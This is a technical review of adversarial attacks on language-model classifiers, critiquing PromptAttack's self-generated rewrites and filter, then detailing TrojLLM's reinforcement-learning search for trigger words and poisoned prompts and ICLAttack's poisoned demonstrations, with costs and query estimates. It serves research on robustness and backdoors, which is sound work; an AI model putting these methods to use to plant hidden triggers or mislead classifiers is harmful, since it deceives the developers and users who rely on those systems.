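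The filtering favored AdvGLUE. Xu and colleagues did not filter it because its creators had already done so, but they required PromptAttack's rewrites to reach AdvGLUE's average BERTScore, which many of AdvGLUE's own examples must miss. When they applied the same BERTScore threshold to all the attacks, PromptAttack's advantage grew. At a threshold of 0.95 on QNLI, its few-shot ensemble had an attack success rate of almost 48%, while both datasets were under 10%.

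With the filter, demonstrations raised the ASR on GPT-3.5 from 42.54% to 48.34% because more of the misleading rewrites stayed close enough to the original to pass. Without the filter, they made almost no difference. On Llama2-7B, demonstrations lowered the ASR. The smaller model copied their layout, returning the original sentence, an arrow and then a new sentence, and the filter rejected many of these outputs.

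Some of the averages combine very different results. On QNLI, the ensemble attack on Llama2-7B has an average ASR of 45.62%, but it succeeded on 5% to 7% of inputs when the task description contained no solved examples and on 83% to 88% when it did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the examples confused the small model. The published figures for the first MNLI test set also disagree in several places. For the few-shot ensemble on GPT-3.5, the results for the four styles of task description average 56.4%, but the main table gives 45.97%. For AdvGLUE++, the separate results average 7.2% on Llama2-7B and 4.95% on GPT-3.5, but the main table gives 15.50% and 6.73%. If the separate results are right, the errors have little effect on the overall averages. The few-shot ensemble's average on GPT-3.5 rises from 48.3% to 50.1%, and the two AdvGLUE++ averages fall by less than 1.5 points.

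Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is more robust than Llama 2, and that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 seems more vulnerable than the smaller one. The ASR alone cannot establish either claim, because the model being attacked also writes the misleading sentences. A high ASR may mean that a model classifies badly, or that it is good at writing such sentences when asked. A fair comparison of classifiers would give every model the same sentences, as the transfer tests do.

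### Nine attempts against one

AdvGLUE offers one altered version of each sentence, while the ensemble gets nine attempts at each. The ASR of each edit on its own shows how much the extra attempts matter. All figures are percentages for GPT-3.5.

| Edit | Average, no demonstrations | Average, with demonstrations | SST-2, no demonstrations | SST-2, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (misspell words) | 10.09 | 10.05 | 4.31 | 3.13 |
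| C2 (change letters) | 14.60 | 16.58 | 17.76 | 18.87 |
| C3 (add characters) | 8.85 | 10.37 | 3.87 | 5.51 |
| W1 (synonyms) | 3.23 | 6.76 | 1.38 | 6.44 |
| W2 (delete words) | 5.31 | 8.41 | 4.88 | 6.20 |
| W3 (add words) | 9.67 | 13.36 | 21.69 | 33.66 |
| S1 (add a handle) | 13.70 | 15.23 | 22.36 | 25.75 |
| S2 (paraphrase) | 9.57 | 14.96 | 10.41 | 39.18 |
| S3 (change syntax) | 11.75 | 16.99 | 17.55 | 48.87 |

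No single edit averages more than 16.99%, well below AdvGLUE's 25.51%. The ensemble's lead therefore comes from trying nine edits and counting a success if any of them works. This is a reasonable way to measure whether an attacker can get one review misclassified, since the attacker needs only one success and can make 18 queries, but it is misleading as a comparison of how strong the rewrites are.

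If the nine edits succeeded independently of one another, at least one would work on a share of inputs equal to

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{9}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the ASR of edit $i$. With the averages for the few-shot variant, this comes to about 70%. The actual figure is 48%, so successes overlap: some inputs are vulnerable to several edits and many to none. A tenth kind of edit would probably add less than its own ASR suggests.

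Random variation could also help an attacker who tries nine times. Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5's default settings, under which the model samples its answers, and set the temperature to zero only for their printed examples. If a model changed its answer at random on 2% of checks, nine checks would produce at least one wrong answer on 17% of inputs, even if the edits had no effect. The rate of random changes on SST-2 was probably below 2%, because synonym replacement succeeded on only 1.38% of inputs there. Submitting each unaltered sentence nine times would show how often random variation alone produces a wrong answer.

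The results only partly support Xu and colleagues' claim that sentence edits are stronger than character and word edits. Without demonstrations, the best edit is C2, which changes one or two letters, and the three sentence edits average only slightly more than the three character edits (11.7% against 11.2%). With demonstrations, the averages are 15.7% and 12.3%, and S3 becomes the best edit, but only because of its result on SST-2. On each of the other five test sets, C2 with demonstrations beats every other edit, averaging 16.1% across the five, compared with 10.6% for S3.

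On SST-2, demonstrations raised the ASR from 10% to 39% for paraphrasing and from 18% to 49% for syntax changes. These edits give the model the most freedom to alter what a review says, so one would need to check that the rewritten reviews still matched their positive or negative labels before treating the increase as evidence of a weak classifier.

### Whether a high BERTScore preserves the label

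Xu and colleagues argue that an ASR without the filter is meaningless, because an adversarial example must by definition keep the original sentence's meaning. They support this with examples from AdvGLUE++ that have a BERTScore below 0.85. In one, "Rock band Phish holds final concert in Vermont" became "Rock band Pish clasp fial crnceot in green", with a score of 0.80. Misjudging the second sentence is not an interesting mistake. Their own unfiltered results also support the argument. Without the filter, the few-shot ensemble had an ASR of 99.86% on SST-2 with Llama2-7B, but one of that model's outputs for this task turned a complaint that the humour "falls flat" into a statement that it "resonates deeply".

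These examples show that sentences with low scores have often lost their meaning. The filter relies on the converse, that sentences with high scores have kept it, and this is much less certain. Take a sentence of $n$ words and replace one of them with a word whose vector has similarity $s$ to the old one. If the other words keep their vectors, then $p$ and $q$ are both at least $(n - 1 + s)/n$, so

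$$h_{\text{bert}} \ge 1 - \frac{1 - s}{n}$$

Xu and colleagues scale similarities between 0 and 1, so replacing one word in an $n$-word sentence with a completely unrelated one still leaves a score of at least $1 - 1/n$. For $n = 15$ that is 0.9333, just above the SST-2 threshold of 0.93275. Replacing "bad" with "good" in a review of 15 words or more would therefore pass both parts of the filter. The vectors of the neighbouring words also shift, which lowers the score somewhat, but opposites tend to appear in similar contexts, so $s$ is usually well above zero. The filter mostly limits how much of a sentence changes, so it can miss a one-word change that reverses the sentiment.

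In one successful attack that Xu and colleagues print, the original review says that a film with "virtually no interesting elements" is an endurance challenge. The attack changed the syntax and made the film "an exhilarating triple-espresso endurance challenge", which GPT-3.5 called positive. Another edit, which was supposed to add neutral words, inserted "effectively" into a remark about a character's late appearance. A third, on their project page, changed one letter to turn "really bad movies" into "really sad movies". A reader could still call all three reviews negative, but "exhilarating" is praise, and a classifier that responds to it is not obviously wrong. An added smiley is debatable too, since people use one to signal that they are joking.

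The direct way to settle this is to ask people to label the rewritten sentences. Jin and colleagues did so for TextFooler: they mixed original and altered texts, had two native speakers classify each one, and compared the answers. Xu and colleagues report no such test. Studies of other attacks suggest that the damage varies a good deal:

- *LimeAttack* (2023) had two judges examine 200 altered film reviews. They rated the similarity to the originals at 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the official labels fell from 81.2% to 76.7%.
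- For the BERT-ATTACK method, Li and colleagues took the majority vote of three annotators. It matched the label on 85% of altered film reviews but only 70% of altered MNLI pairs. They explain that the two sentences in a pair share many words, so changing those words makes the relation between the sentences hard to judge.
- *SemAttack* (2022), one of the attacks behind AdvGLUE++, reports human accuracy of 93.9% on altered Yelp reviews, about two points lower than on the originals, from a sample of 50 of each.

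The MNLI result matters most here because five of PromptAttack's six test sets use pairs of texts. In QQP, a paraphrase that drops one detail can turn two equivalent questions into different ones, making "not duplicate" the correct answer.

Automatic similarity scores have a poor record in such tests. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that a high score from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a different measure from BERTScore, did not guarantee that people saw the same meaning in both texts. It also warns that the question judges are asked affects their answers, since people comparing two long, nearly identical texts tend to call them similar without looking closely. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls measuring sentence similarity an open problem, so it counts an attack as successful only if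 human annotators also find the two sentences similar.

PromptAttack's ASR on SST-2 is therefore best read as an upper estimate. If one in five of the successful rewrites had changed the sentiment, the ASR would fall from 75% to 60%. The share could be higher for paraphrases and is probably close to zero for random handles, which add no opinion about a film. The handles alone misled GPT-3.5 on 22% of SST-2 reviews without demonstrations. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in the classifier than the higher rates for changed syntax.

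### Newer models

There is little evidence on later models, and it is unfavourable to PromptAttack. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) ran the few-shot ensemble on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024. They used five datasets of spam, hateful or offensive speech, toxic comments and false news, and tried to make each model classify the harmful texts as harmless. They removed both parts of the filter to maximise the attack's chance of success. The ASR was zero in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and at most 1.15% in the others. On GPT-3.5 without the filter, Xu and colleagues had measured ASRs between 43% and 94%, depending on the task.

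Sultana and colleagues argue that PromptAttack failed because small changes and noise no longer mislead newer models. This may well be part of the explanation, but they changed the tasks as well as the models. A spam message with a typo or a random handle is still plainly spam, whereas SST-2 contains short fragments of reviews whose tone can be hard to judge out of context. Separating the two causes would require testing GPT-4o on SST-2 or GPT-3.5 on the spam messages. They were also presenting a rival method, so they had no particular reason to adapt PromptAttack to the new tasks.

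Rewriting by a language model can still mislead the new models. In the rival method, one model explains why the target gave its answer, another turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, and the process repeats until the target is misled, for up to eight rounds. On GPT-4o, its ASR was between 47% and 97%, at an average cost of seven cents per text. GPT-4o did the rewriting here too, so refusals to rewrite harmful text cannot fully explain PromptAttack's near-zero results. However, Sultana and colleagues report that the rewritten hateful texts were often less aggressive, and that placeholders often replaced the suspicious links and phone numbers in spam, so the harmless label may again have been correct for some of these texts.

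Other researchers have tested only part of PromptAttack. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses a baseline called "Self-Fool Word Sub", which asks the model to replace words with synonyms and tries again up to twenty times if the label stays the same. This corresponds to W1, the weakest of the nine edits on GPT-3.5, so a method that beats this baseline would not necessarily beat the full ensemble. There seems to be no published test of the ensemble on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Xu and colleagues released the sentences they produced against GPT-3.5 as a dataset, AdvGLUE-GPT, which anyone can run on a current model. But for any model other than GPT-3.5, the dataset has the limitation they criticised in AdvGLUE, since its sentences were written to mislead a different model.

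## TrojLLM: searching for trigger words and poisoned prompts

A TrojLLM attacker searches once, in advance, for a trigger word and a prompt that work together, and can then reuse them on any number of reviews, whereas PromptAttack needs a new rewrite for each input. *TrojPrompt* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first tested the method on nine models from the BERT and GPT-2 families. Xue and colleagues then renamed it TrojLLM and extended it to larger models, including GPT-4.

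### The joint objective

Let $s$ be the task prompt, $\tau$ the trigger, $x \oplus \tau$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $f_s$ the classifier that results from wrapping every input in $s$. The attacker wants the target label $y^*$ whenever the trigger is present. In this notation, the objective is

$$\max_{s,\,\tau}\; \sum_{(x,\,y)\in D_c} R\big(f_s(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x,\,y^*)\in D_p} R\big(f_s(x\oplus\tau),\, y^*\big)$$

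$D_c$ contains ordinary examples with their correct labels, and $D_p$ contains examples that will carry the trigger, each paired with the target label. The reward $R$ is a number that rises as the classifier gives the desired label more clearly. The first sum measures accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the second measures the attack's success. Both depend on the same prompt, so a change that raises one can lower the other.

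The attacker can't try every combination of prompt and trigger. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a four-token prompt and a one-token trigger can combine in $50{,}000^5$ ways, or about $3 \times 10^{23}$. The attacker also has no gradients from the victim model to narrow the search, so Xue and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards.

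### A small network that proposes prompts

The search method comes from Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPrompt*, who wanted better prompts and had no attack in mind. They use a second, much smaller language model, distilGPT-2, to propose prompts for the large one. It has 82 million parameters, all of them frozen, and a small trainable layer sits just before its output. Together these form the policy network, which works as follows:

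1. distilGPT-2 reads the prompt as far as it has been written (at the start, only the placeholder word "classification") and turns it into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. The trainable layer, which has 2,048 hidden units, changes this vector.
3. distilGPT-2's own output step converts the changed vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program draws the next prompt token from the 256 most probable.
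4. Once the prompt is complete, the program sends it to the victim model with each labelled example and calculates the average reward.
5. The program adjusts the trainable layer so that tokens from well-rewarded prompts become more likely.

Step 5 uses gradients only from the policy network, which runs on the attacker's own computer, so the attacker needs nothing from the victim model except its answers. Training changes only the layer's 3.1 million parameters, and Deng and colleagues discard the whole network at the end because the result they need is a few words of text.

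In each step, the program draws 16 prompts and compares their rewards. If $R$ is the reward of one prompt, Deng and colleagues convert it into

$$z = \frac{R - \text{mean of the batch}}{\text{standard deviation of the batch}}$$

so that a prompt gets credit for beating the other 15. If the batch has a mean reward of −20 and a standard deviation of 30, a prompt with a reward of +40 gets a score of 2.

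Honest users also benefit from searching for prompts. With 32 labelled reviews from SST-2 and an unmodified RoBERTa-large, Deng and colleagues found two-token prompts that averaged 90.3% accuracy and five-token prompts that averaged 92.5%, while the hand-written "It was" scored 82.8%. The best prompts are mostly gibberish. One prompt for rewriting sentences in a different tone was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", and prompts forced to be fluent did much worse on that task.

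Both findings make it easier to distribute a poisoned prompt. A developer has a good reason to download an optimised prompt and will expect it to look strange. One of TrojLLM's poisoned prompts for RoBERTa-large is "ExecutiveReviewerRate Absolutely", which is no stranger than many optimised prompts that haven't been poisoned.

### The reward

The reward depends on the gap between the probability of the desired label and that of its strongest rival. For a desired label $c$,

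$$\text{gap}(c) = P(c) - \max_{c' \neq c} P(c') \qquad\qquad R = \begin{cases} 200 \times \text{gap}(c) & \text{if } \text{gap}(c) > 0 \\ 180 \times \text{gap}(c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Deng and colleagues chose 180 and 200 by testing on validation data, and Xue and colleagues use the same two numbers.

Suppose the target label is "positive" and the program is testing triggers on a hostile review. With the first trigger, the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 and "negative" 0.70, so the gap is −0.40 and the reward is −0.40 × 180 = −72. With the second trigger, "positive" gets 0.60 and "negative" 0.40, so the gap is +0.20 and the reward is +0.20 × 200 = +40. The first trigger failed, but −72 is still better than the −180 it would have received if the classifier had given "negative" a probability of 1, and the search can use that difference to find better triggers.

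If the interface returns only a label, the program assigns that label a probability of 1 and every other label a probability of 0. The gap is then −1 or +1, so the reward is −180 or +200.

Only the label-only version of the reward jumps when a prediction becomes correct, although Deng and colleagues describe their reward as including a sudden increase at that point. With probabilities, the formula above gives a reward of zero when the gap is zero, and the reward rises about 11% faster when the gap is positive than when it is negative.

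Using the gap matters more than the two weights. Deng and colleagues warn that if the reward is simply the probability of the correct label, the search may settle on a prompt that pushes a single class for every input. For example, a good prompt might give the correct label word a probability of 0.12 and the wrong one 0.03 on every review, with the rest spread over other words, while a useless prompt gives "great" 0.90 and "terrible" 0 whatever the review. On an even mix of positive and negative reviews, the useless prompt gives the correct word an average probability of 0.45, so a reward based on that probability would rank it above the good prompt. With the gap, the good prompt gets 0.09 × 200 = +18 on every review, while the useless one gets +180 on positive reviews and −162 on negative ones, an average of +9.

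### Why searching for everything at once fails

When accuracy is the only goal, the gap protects against prompts that always give the same answer. Adding the attack to the objective removes this protection, because a prompt that always produces the target label is a perfect attack as measured by the second sum. The table shows the average rewards of three idealised prompts, assuming that the classifier is always fully confident, the two classes are equally common, and $D_p$ contains reviews from both.

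| Behaviour with the prompt | Ordinary reviews | Triggered reviews | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the target label | +10 | +200 | 210 |
| Always correct, trigger has no effect | +200 | +10 | 210 |
| Correct without the trigger, target label with it | +200 | +200 | 400 |

The third prompt is the one the attacker wants, but the other two are much easier to find. The first needs only words that make "great" a likely continuation, and the second is just a good prompt. A search that reaches either of them can get stuck, because most small changes will lower the reward before they raise it. If $D_p$ contains only truly negative reviews, the second prompt's sum falls to 20 while the first keeps its 210, so the reward favours constant answers more strongly.

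Xue and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to a conflict between accuracy and attack success, which makes the search unstable. They found the same conflict when they tried to plant the Trojan through training examples. They adapted three older methods, whose triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure and learned synonyms. On CR, a set of product reviews, the ASR rose as they added more poisoned examples, but the ACC fell significantly. With only 32 training examples, even a few poisoned ones make up a large share.

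### Three separate searches

TrojLLM avoids the conflict by splitting the task into three stages.

The first stage is an ordinary RLPrompt search for a short, high-accuracy prompt, which Xue and colleagues call the prompt seed. The seed is two tokens long in all their experiments. This stage does not involve the attack and maximises only the first sum in the objective.

In the second stage, the seed stays fixed while a new policy network of the same design searches for a trigger. The reward measures only how strongly the model assigns the target label to triggered examples. ACC can't fall during this stage, because it is measured without the trigger and the prompt hasn't changed. An attacker who already knew the film site's prompt could start at this stage, using that prompt as the seed, and would not need to persuade the developer to download anything.

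The third stage, progressive prompt poisoning, keeps the seed's tokens and adds more after them (two in the main experiments). The network starts with its parameters from the end of the first stage, and the reward now includes both goals. When Xue and colleagues instead searched for an entirely new prompt with the trigger already chosen, both ACC and ASR dropped substantially. Changing a single token can alter how the model processes the rest of the text, so a trigger that works with one prompt may fail with another.

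Searching in stages reduces the number of candidates from $3 \times 10^{23}$ to about five billion: 2.5 billion two-token seeds, 50,000 one-token triggers and 2.5 billion two-token extensions. The drawback is that it excludes any combination whose first two tokens would make a poor prompt by themselves.

In the third stage, the program adds the gap for an ordinary input to the gap for a triggered one, then multiplies the sum by 180 or 200. Suppose the classifier narrowly misjudges the ordinary review, with a gap of −0.10, and confidently gives the triggered one the target label, with a gap of +0.90. The sum is +0.80 and the reward is +160, even though one of the two answers is wrong. The reward alone does little to protect accuracy, and most of the protection probably comes from the fixed seed.

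### Results on five datasets

The experiments used 16 labelled examples per class for the search and another 16 per class for validation. The five datasets were SST-2, AG's News, CR, MR (film reviews, like SST-2) and Subj (sentences labelled as subjective or objective). Each test set had between 1,800 and 7,600 texts. The eight victim models in the later version were BERT-large, DeBERTa-large, RoBERTa-large, GPT2-large, GPT-J, Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Xue and colleagues compared the stages on RoBERTa-large and GPT2-large, using a three-token trigger for AG's News and a one-token trigger for the other four datasets.

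Each cell gives ACC and then ASR, in per cent, for RoBERTa-large.

| Dataset | Prompt and trigger together | Prompt only, with a fixed rare word as trigger | Seed, then trigger | Seed, then trigger, then added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 76.1 / 52.9 | 47.3 / 98.1 | 91.9 / 93.7 | 93.7 / 96.7 |
| MR | 69.0 / 54.8 | 57.7 / 93.8 | 89.2 / 86.7 | 88.3 / 95.2 |
| CR | 73.1 / 60.3 | 54.0 / 94.5 | 88.7 / 90.1 | 88.4 / 95.9 |
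| Subj | 61.4 / 60.7 | 51.6 / 97.4 | 83.1 / 94.3 | 83.4 / 98.0 |
| AG's News | 58.3 / 27.4 | 26.1 / 93.9 | 80.4 / 94.2 | 82.9 / 98.6 |

The prompt-only results look like the first of the two easy solutions, with an ASR near 100% and an ACC near chance. This makes sense because a fixed rare word such as "cf" gives the model almost no information, and the simplest way for the prompt to increase the attack reward is to push the target label all the time. The figures don't prove this, however, because a classifier that guessed at random without the trigger would also have an ACC of 50%, and the 98.1% ASR would then be a real effect of the trigger. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how often reviews of the other class get the target label without the trigger, which Xue and colleagues don't report.

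The joint search seems to have found the other easy solution, a trigger with almost no effect. If ASR counts all inputs, one with no effect at all would score about 50% with two balanced classes and 25% with four, and the joint search reached 52.9% on SST-2 and 27.4% on AG's News. Xue and colleagues write that the joint search often gives a high ASR and a low ACC, such as nearly 100% and about 50% on SST-2, but in their table the prompt-only search has that pattern.

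Unlike these two, the staged attack passes the test. On SST-2, the final prompt misclassifies 6.3% of ordinary reviews. Even if all those errors gave the target label to reviews of the other class, only 12.6% of that class would receive it without the trigger. With the trigger, 3.3% of the reviews counted in the ASR do not receive the target label. If the ASR counts all reviews and those exceptions all belong to the other class, 93.4% of that class still receives the target label. The trigger therefore raises the rate from at most 12.6% to at least 93.4%, however Xue and colleagues calculated the ASR.

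Most of this effect is already present after the second stage. The added prompt tokens raised the ASR by an average of 5.1 percentage points on RoBERTa-large and 3.2 on GPT2-large, where the complete attack reached between 96.9% and 98.8%. In these tests, the trigger therefore worked nearly as well with an unpoisoned prompt, which matters for whether the poisoned prompt should be called a Trojan.

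Xue and colleagues note that poisoning sometimes improves accuracy, for example from 80.4% to 82.9% on AG's News. The poisoned prompt's extra length may explain this. Deng and colleagues found that lengthening clean prompts from two tokens to five also raised accuracy on the same dataset, from 76.8% to 80.2%. A fair comparison would use a clean prompt with four tokens, the same length as the poisoned one. The ablation also gives no spread between runs, so a difference of one or two points between two searches may be due to chance.

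Few-shot searches can overfit. *TrojFSP* (2024), a later paper on planting Trojans in prompts, reports this problem for both ASR and clean accuracy. A trigger that succeeds on all 32 search examples could have a true success rate of 91%. Xue and colleagues measured their results on much larger test sets, so overfitting would lower the reported ASR, not inflate it. It is still a practical problem for an attacker, who may not have a large test set to check a trigger on.

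### Longer triggers on AG's News

A one-token trigger was not enough on AG's News. The next table gives the ASR on RoBERTa-large for triggers of one to four tokens, with and without extra tokens in the prompt.

| Trigger length | Seed only | One token added to prompt | Two tokens added to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.79 | 46.92 | 61.29 |
| 2 | 70.33 | 76.80 | 94.43 |
| 3 | 94.17 | 96.18 | 98.58 |
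| 4 | 97.31 | 98.01 | 98.83 |

The ACC stayed between 80.2% and 82.9% throughout. If ASR counts all articles, a trigger with no effect would score about 25%, so the 40.79% for a single token is even weaker than it looks.

Xue and colleagues attribute the need for longer triggers to the length of the texts. The AG's News items average 38 words, twice as many as the SST-2 sentences, and one extra word has less influence in a longer text. But AG's News also has four labels instead of two, so the trigger has to make the target label score higher than three others. A single word also rarely settles whether an article is about business or technology, while one strong adjective can decide the tone of a short review. Testing long film reviews with two labels would show how much of the difference is due to length.

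These results are the strongest argument for poisoning the prompt. Adding two tokens to the prompt raised the ASR by 24 points for a two-token trigger, but by only 1.5 points for a four-token trigger, which already worked well without them. A two-token trigger with two added prompt tokens also did slightly better than a three-token trigger with the seed alone. Moving words from the trigger to the prompt helps the attacker because readers can see the trigger in every review that contains it, while the prompt stays on the developer's server.

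### GPT-4 and attacks with labels only

On GPT-4, Xue and colleagues report an ACC of 87.9% and an ASR of 96.8%. If the classes are balanced, the same reasoning as for RoBERTa-large shows that at most 24.2% of reviews in the other class could have received the target label without the trigger, and at least 93.6% received it with the trigger. The attack clearly worked, but the accuracy is less impressive, because RoBERTa-large, a far weaker model, scored 93.7% with its own poisoned prompt. A developer who compared the downloaded prompt with a plain instruction on GPT-4 might find that the instruction did better, and would then have no reason to use the poisoned prompt. Optimised prompts had a clearer advantage with older models, which respond less well to instructions.

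Xue and colleagues also ran the search with and without access to probabilities. Across models including RoBERTa-large, GPT-J, GPT-3 and Llama 2, the average ASR was 94.88% with probabilities and 93.70% with labels alone. The difference is surprisingly small, given that altering a single review is much harder with only a label.

The explanation is probably that TrojLLM's reward is an average over many examples. Each label is all or nothing, but the number of correct labels isn't. If a prompt gets 20 of 32 examples right, its average label-only reward is

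$$\frac{20 \times 200 - 12 \times 180}{32} = 57.5$$

and with 21 right it is 69.4. The program can therefore see a small improvement without any probabilities. A provider that stops returning them makes adversarial examples more expensive, but it would do little against a search for a universal trigger, at least while the attacker can afford the queries.

One table in the paper lists example prompts and triggers with their ACC and ASR. The figures for RoBERTa-large match the results with probabilities, while those for GPT-J, GPT-3 and Llama 2 match the results with labels only. This makes it harder to use the table to compare how vulnerable the models are, because the type of feedback differs too.

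### Triggers that already have a meaning

The triggers for SST-2 include " great", " congratulated", "enhances", "Thank", "Keep" and "Join", where a leading space is part of the token. The target label appears to be "positive", and the first few triggers would also push a human reader toward that label. The trigger " great" is also one of the two label words, so the attacker puts the desired answer in the text shortly before the model has to give it, and language models tend to repeat words they have just read.

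Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their universal triggers for this reason, but TrojLLM's reward has no such restriction. A search for the word that most reliably gets reviews classified as positive will naturally include words of praise. If one works, the result is partly due to the classifier responding to the meaning of the text.

The triggers' ordinary meaning can't explain all of their effect, however. Negative reviews often contain a word of praise, and a classifier with 93.7% accuracy must handle most of those correctly. Adding a single "great" to a negative review should not change the classifier's prediction in more than nine cases out of ten. "Keep" and "Join" express no opinion about a film, yet every model in the first version of the table had an ASR above 95%, including those with neutral triggers.

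Two further tests would separate the causes. The first is to add " great" to reviews under the hand-written prompt "It was" and count how many labels change. The second is to try words such as "superb" and "wonderful" under the poisoned prompt. If any word of praise flips the label there, the prompt has made the classifier oversensitive to praise in general, not to a secret word. That flaw would also be easier to discover by accident, because real reviewers often use such words. The prompt's high accuracy on ordinary reviews is some evidence against this possibility, but a direct measurement would be better. This concern hardly applies to the neutral triggers.

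### Rewriting text in a different style

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) say in *BackdoorLLM* that backdoor research has concentrated on images and classification, leaving open-ended text generation underexplored. TrojLLM mostly fits this pattern, but Xue and colleagues ran one test on generated text. GPT-2-xl rewrote sentences in a different style, using a dataset that pairs lines from Shakespeare's plays with modern versions. The attacker wanted the model to rewrite normally without the trigger and, with it, to produce fluent text that kept the meaning but lacked the requested style.

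There are no class probabilities here, so the reward is the sum of three scores for the generated sentence: how much of the content it preserves, how well it matches the style, and how fluent it is. The attacker calculates these scores with separate models, so the victim only has to return text. The table gives the results on 1,400 test sentences.

| Prompt | Trigger | Content | Style | Fluency |
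|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | absent | 48.1 | 67.2 | 86.9 |
| Clean | present | 47.5 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Poisoned | absent | 47.4 | 65.5 | 84.6 |
| Poisoned | present | 46.9 | 32.5 | 84.8 |

The trigger lowered the style score by only 0.4 points with the clean prompt, but by 33 points with the poisoned prompt, which left content and fluency almost unchanged. This control, which the classification experiments lack, shows that the effect depends on the prompt rather than on the trigger alone. On SST-2, by contrast, the trigger succeeded 93.7% of the time before the third stage began.

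The test covers one small model and one task, and the damage is mild because a sentence in the wrong style still keeps the original meaning. Xue and colleagues list dialogue, summarisation and translation as future work. Success on these tasks would be harder to score, because the attacker would need an automatic way to measure whether each output was wrong in the intended way.

### The missing query count

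Xue and colleagues do not say how many queries a complete attack takes, although the number largely determines who could afford one. Deng and colleagues' settings allow a rough estimate. For a two-token prompt, they ran 6,000 steps with 16 prompts each and tested every prompt on all the training examples. With 32 examples, that is

$$6{,}000 \times 16 \times 32 \approx 3.07 \text{ million}$$

evaluations of the victim model, before counting the validation checks every ten steps. If all three TrojLLM stages used these settings, and the third tested each prompt with and without the trigger, the total would be about 12.3 million. At 1.7 cents per query, as in the GPT-6 Astra example above, the search would cost about $209,000.

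The real number may be much lower. As the network settles on good tokens, it proposes the same prompts repeatedly, and a program that stores the answers would not need to repeat those queries. Xue and colleagues may also have used fewer steps, especially for the models behind paid interfaces.

For a one-token trigger, reinforcement learning may not reduce the number of queries. Testing all 50,000 tokens on 32 examples would take 1.6 million queries, about half as many as one stage takes with Deng and colleagues' settings, and would certainly find the best token for those examples. A learned search is more useful for longer triggers, since three tokens already allow 125 trillion combinations.

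Other methods are designed to work within a limited number of API calls. *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-Trained Language Models* (Diao, 2023) describes one that also builds discrete prompts from a black-box model's answers. It learns a probability distribution over the candidate tokens for each position in the prompt and uses a technique to reduce random variation in its estimates. The method improved performance on eight benchmarks with RoBERTa and GPT-3. Like RLPrompt, it was intended for legitimate use, but an attacker could in principle give it a different reward.

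An attacker can easily make millions of queries to an open model the size of RoBERTa-large by running it on their own hardware, where no provider can notice them. Deng and colleagues needed between an hour and a half and four hours per search on a single consumer graphics card, with RoBERTa-large at the upper end.

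## Trojans placed in instructions and examples

TrojLLM's trigger worked nearly as well on SST-2 before Xue and colleagues poisoned the prompt as it did afterward, so it is unclear how much of the Trojan was in the prompt. Other researchers have written Trojans into prompts by hand, as a plain instruction or a few altered examples. These attacks need no search for strange tokens, and they make it easier to see what the prompt contributes.

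### The prompt as a set of parameters

The argument that a prompt can carry a Trojan has three steps:

1. A classifier's answer to the input $x$ is $M_\theta(s, x)$. Once a developer fixes the prompt $s$, only $x$ varies, so $s$ does the same kind of job as the weights $\theta$. Both help to determine which answer each input gets.
2. With some prompts, the model answers ordinary inputs correctly but gives the target label whenever the trigger is present.
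3. Someone who can only send inputs therefore sees the same behaviour as they would from a model with a backdoor in its weights.

Soft prompts are literally parameters. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) divides backdoor attacks into those that retrain all the weights, those that train a small set of added parameters, and those that train nothing and rely on a malicious prompt. It puts prompt tuning, which produces soft prompts, in the second group. A discrete prompt also enters the network as vectors, after the embedding step, but it can only use the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position holds about 15.6 bits of information, and a four-token prompt holds about 62. That is far too little to teach a model anything new, so a short prompt can only select a behaviour that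 the weights already support.

The comparison to a backdoored model also holds only while the prompt stays the same. The weights haven't changed, so the model's other customers are unaffected, and the Trojan disappears when the developer replaces the prompt. The comparison doesn't hold for developers who can read the prompt, because they can inspect it, whereas nobody can find a backdoor by reading several billion weights.

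Whether the trigger really depends on the prompt is a question for experiments. Let $A(s, \tau)$ be the share of inputs from other classes that get the target label when they carry the trigger $\tau$ under the prompt $s$. The prompt's own contribution is

$$A(s_{\text{poisoned}}, \tau) - A(s_{\text{clean}}, \tau)$$

If the poisoned prompt raises the attack success rate (ASR) substantially, the Trojan is in the prompt. If it barely changes the ASR, the attacker has found a universal trigger that would have worked anyway. For TrojLLM on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, going from the seed to the full poisoned prompt raised the ASR from 93.7% to 96.7%, a gain of about three points, or six if the published ASR includes reviews that already had the target label.

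### Poisoned examples with correct labels

In-context learning means learning a task from the demonstrations in a prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents ICLAttack, in which the attacker hides a pattern in the demonstrations.

Suppose the film site's prompt contains twelve labelled example reviews, six of them negative. The attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to the end of four negative reviews and leaves all twelve labels unchanged. Every example with the added sentence is therefore labelled negative. When a visitor submits a favourable review that ends with the same sentence, the model tends to follow this pattern and label it negative.

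Zhao and colleagues used about ten to twelve demonstrations and poisoned four to six of them. They calculated ASR only on inputs that did not already have the target label. For three of Meta's open OPT models, they also tried the trigger with clean demonstrations. The table gives the SST-2 results for these three models in per cent.

| Model | ACC, clean examples | ACC, poisoned examples | ASR, clean examples | ASR, poisoned examples |
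|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 88.85 | 88.03 | 0.99 | 98.68 |
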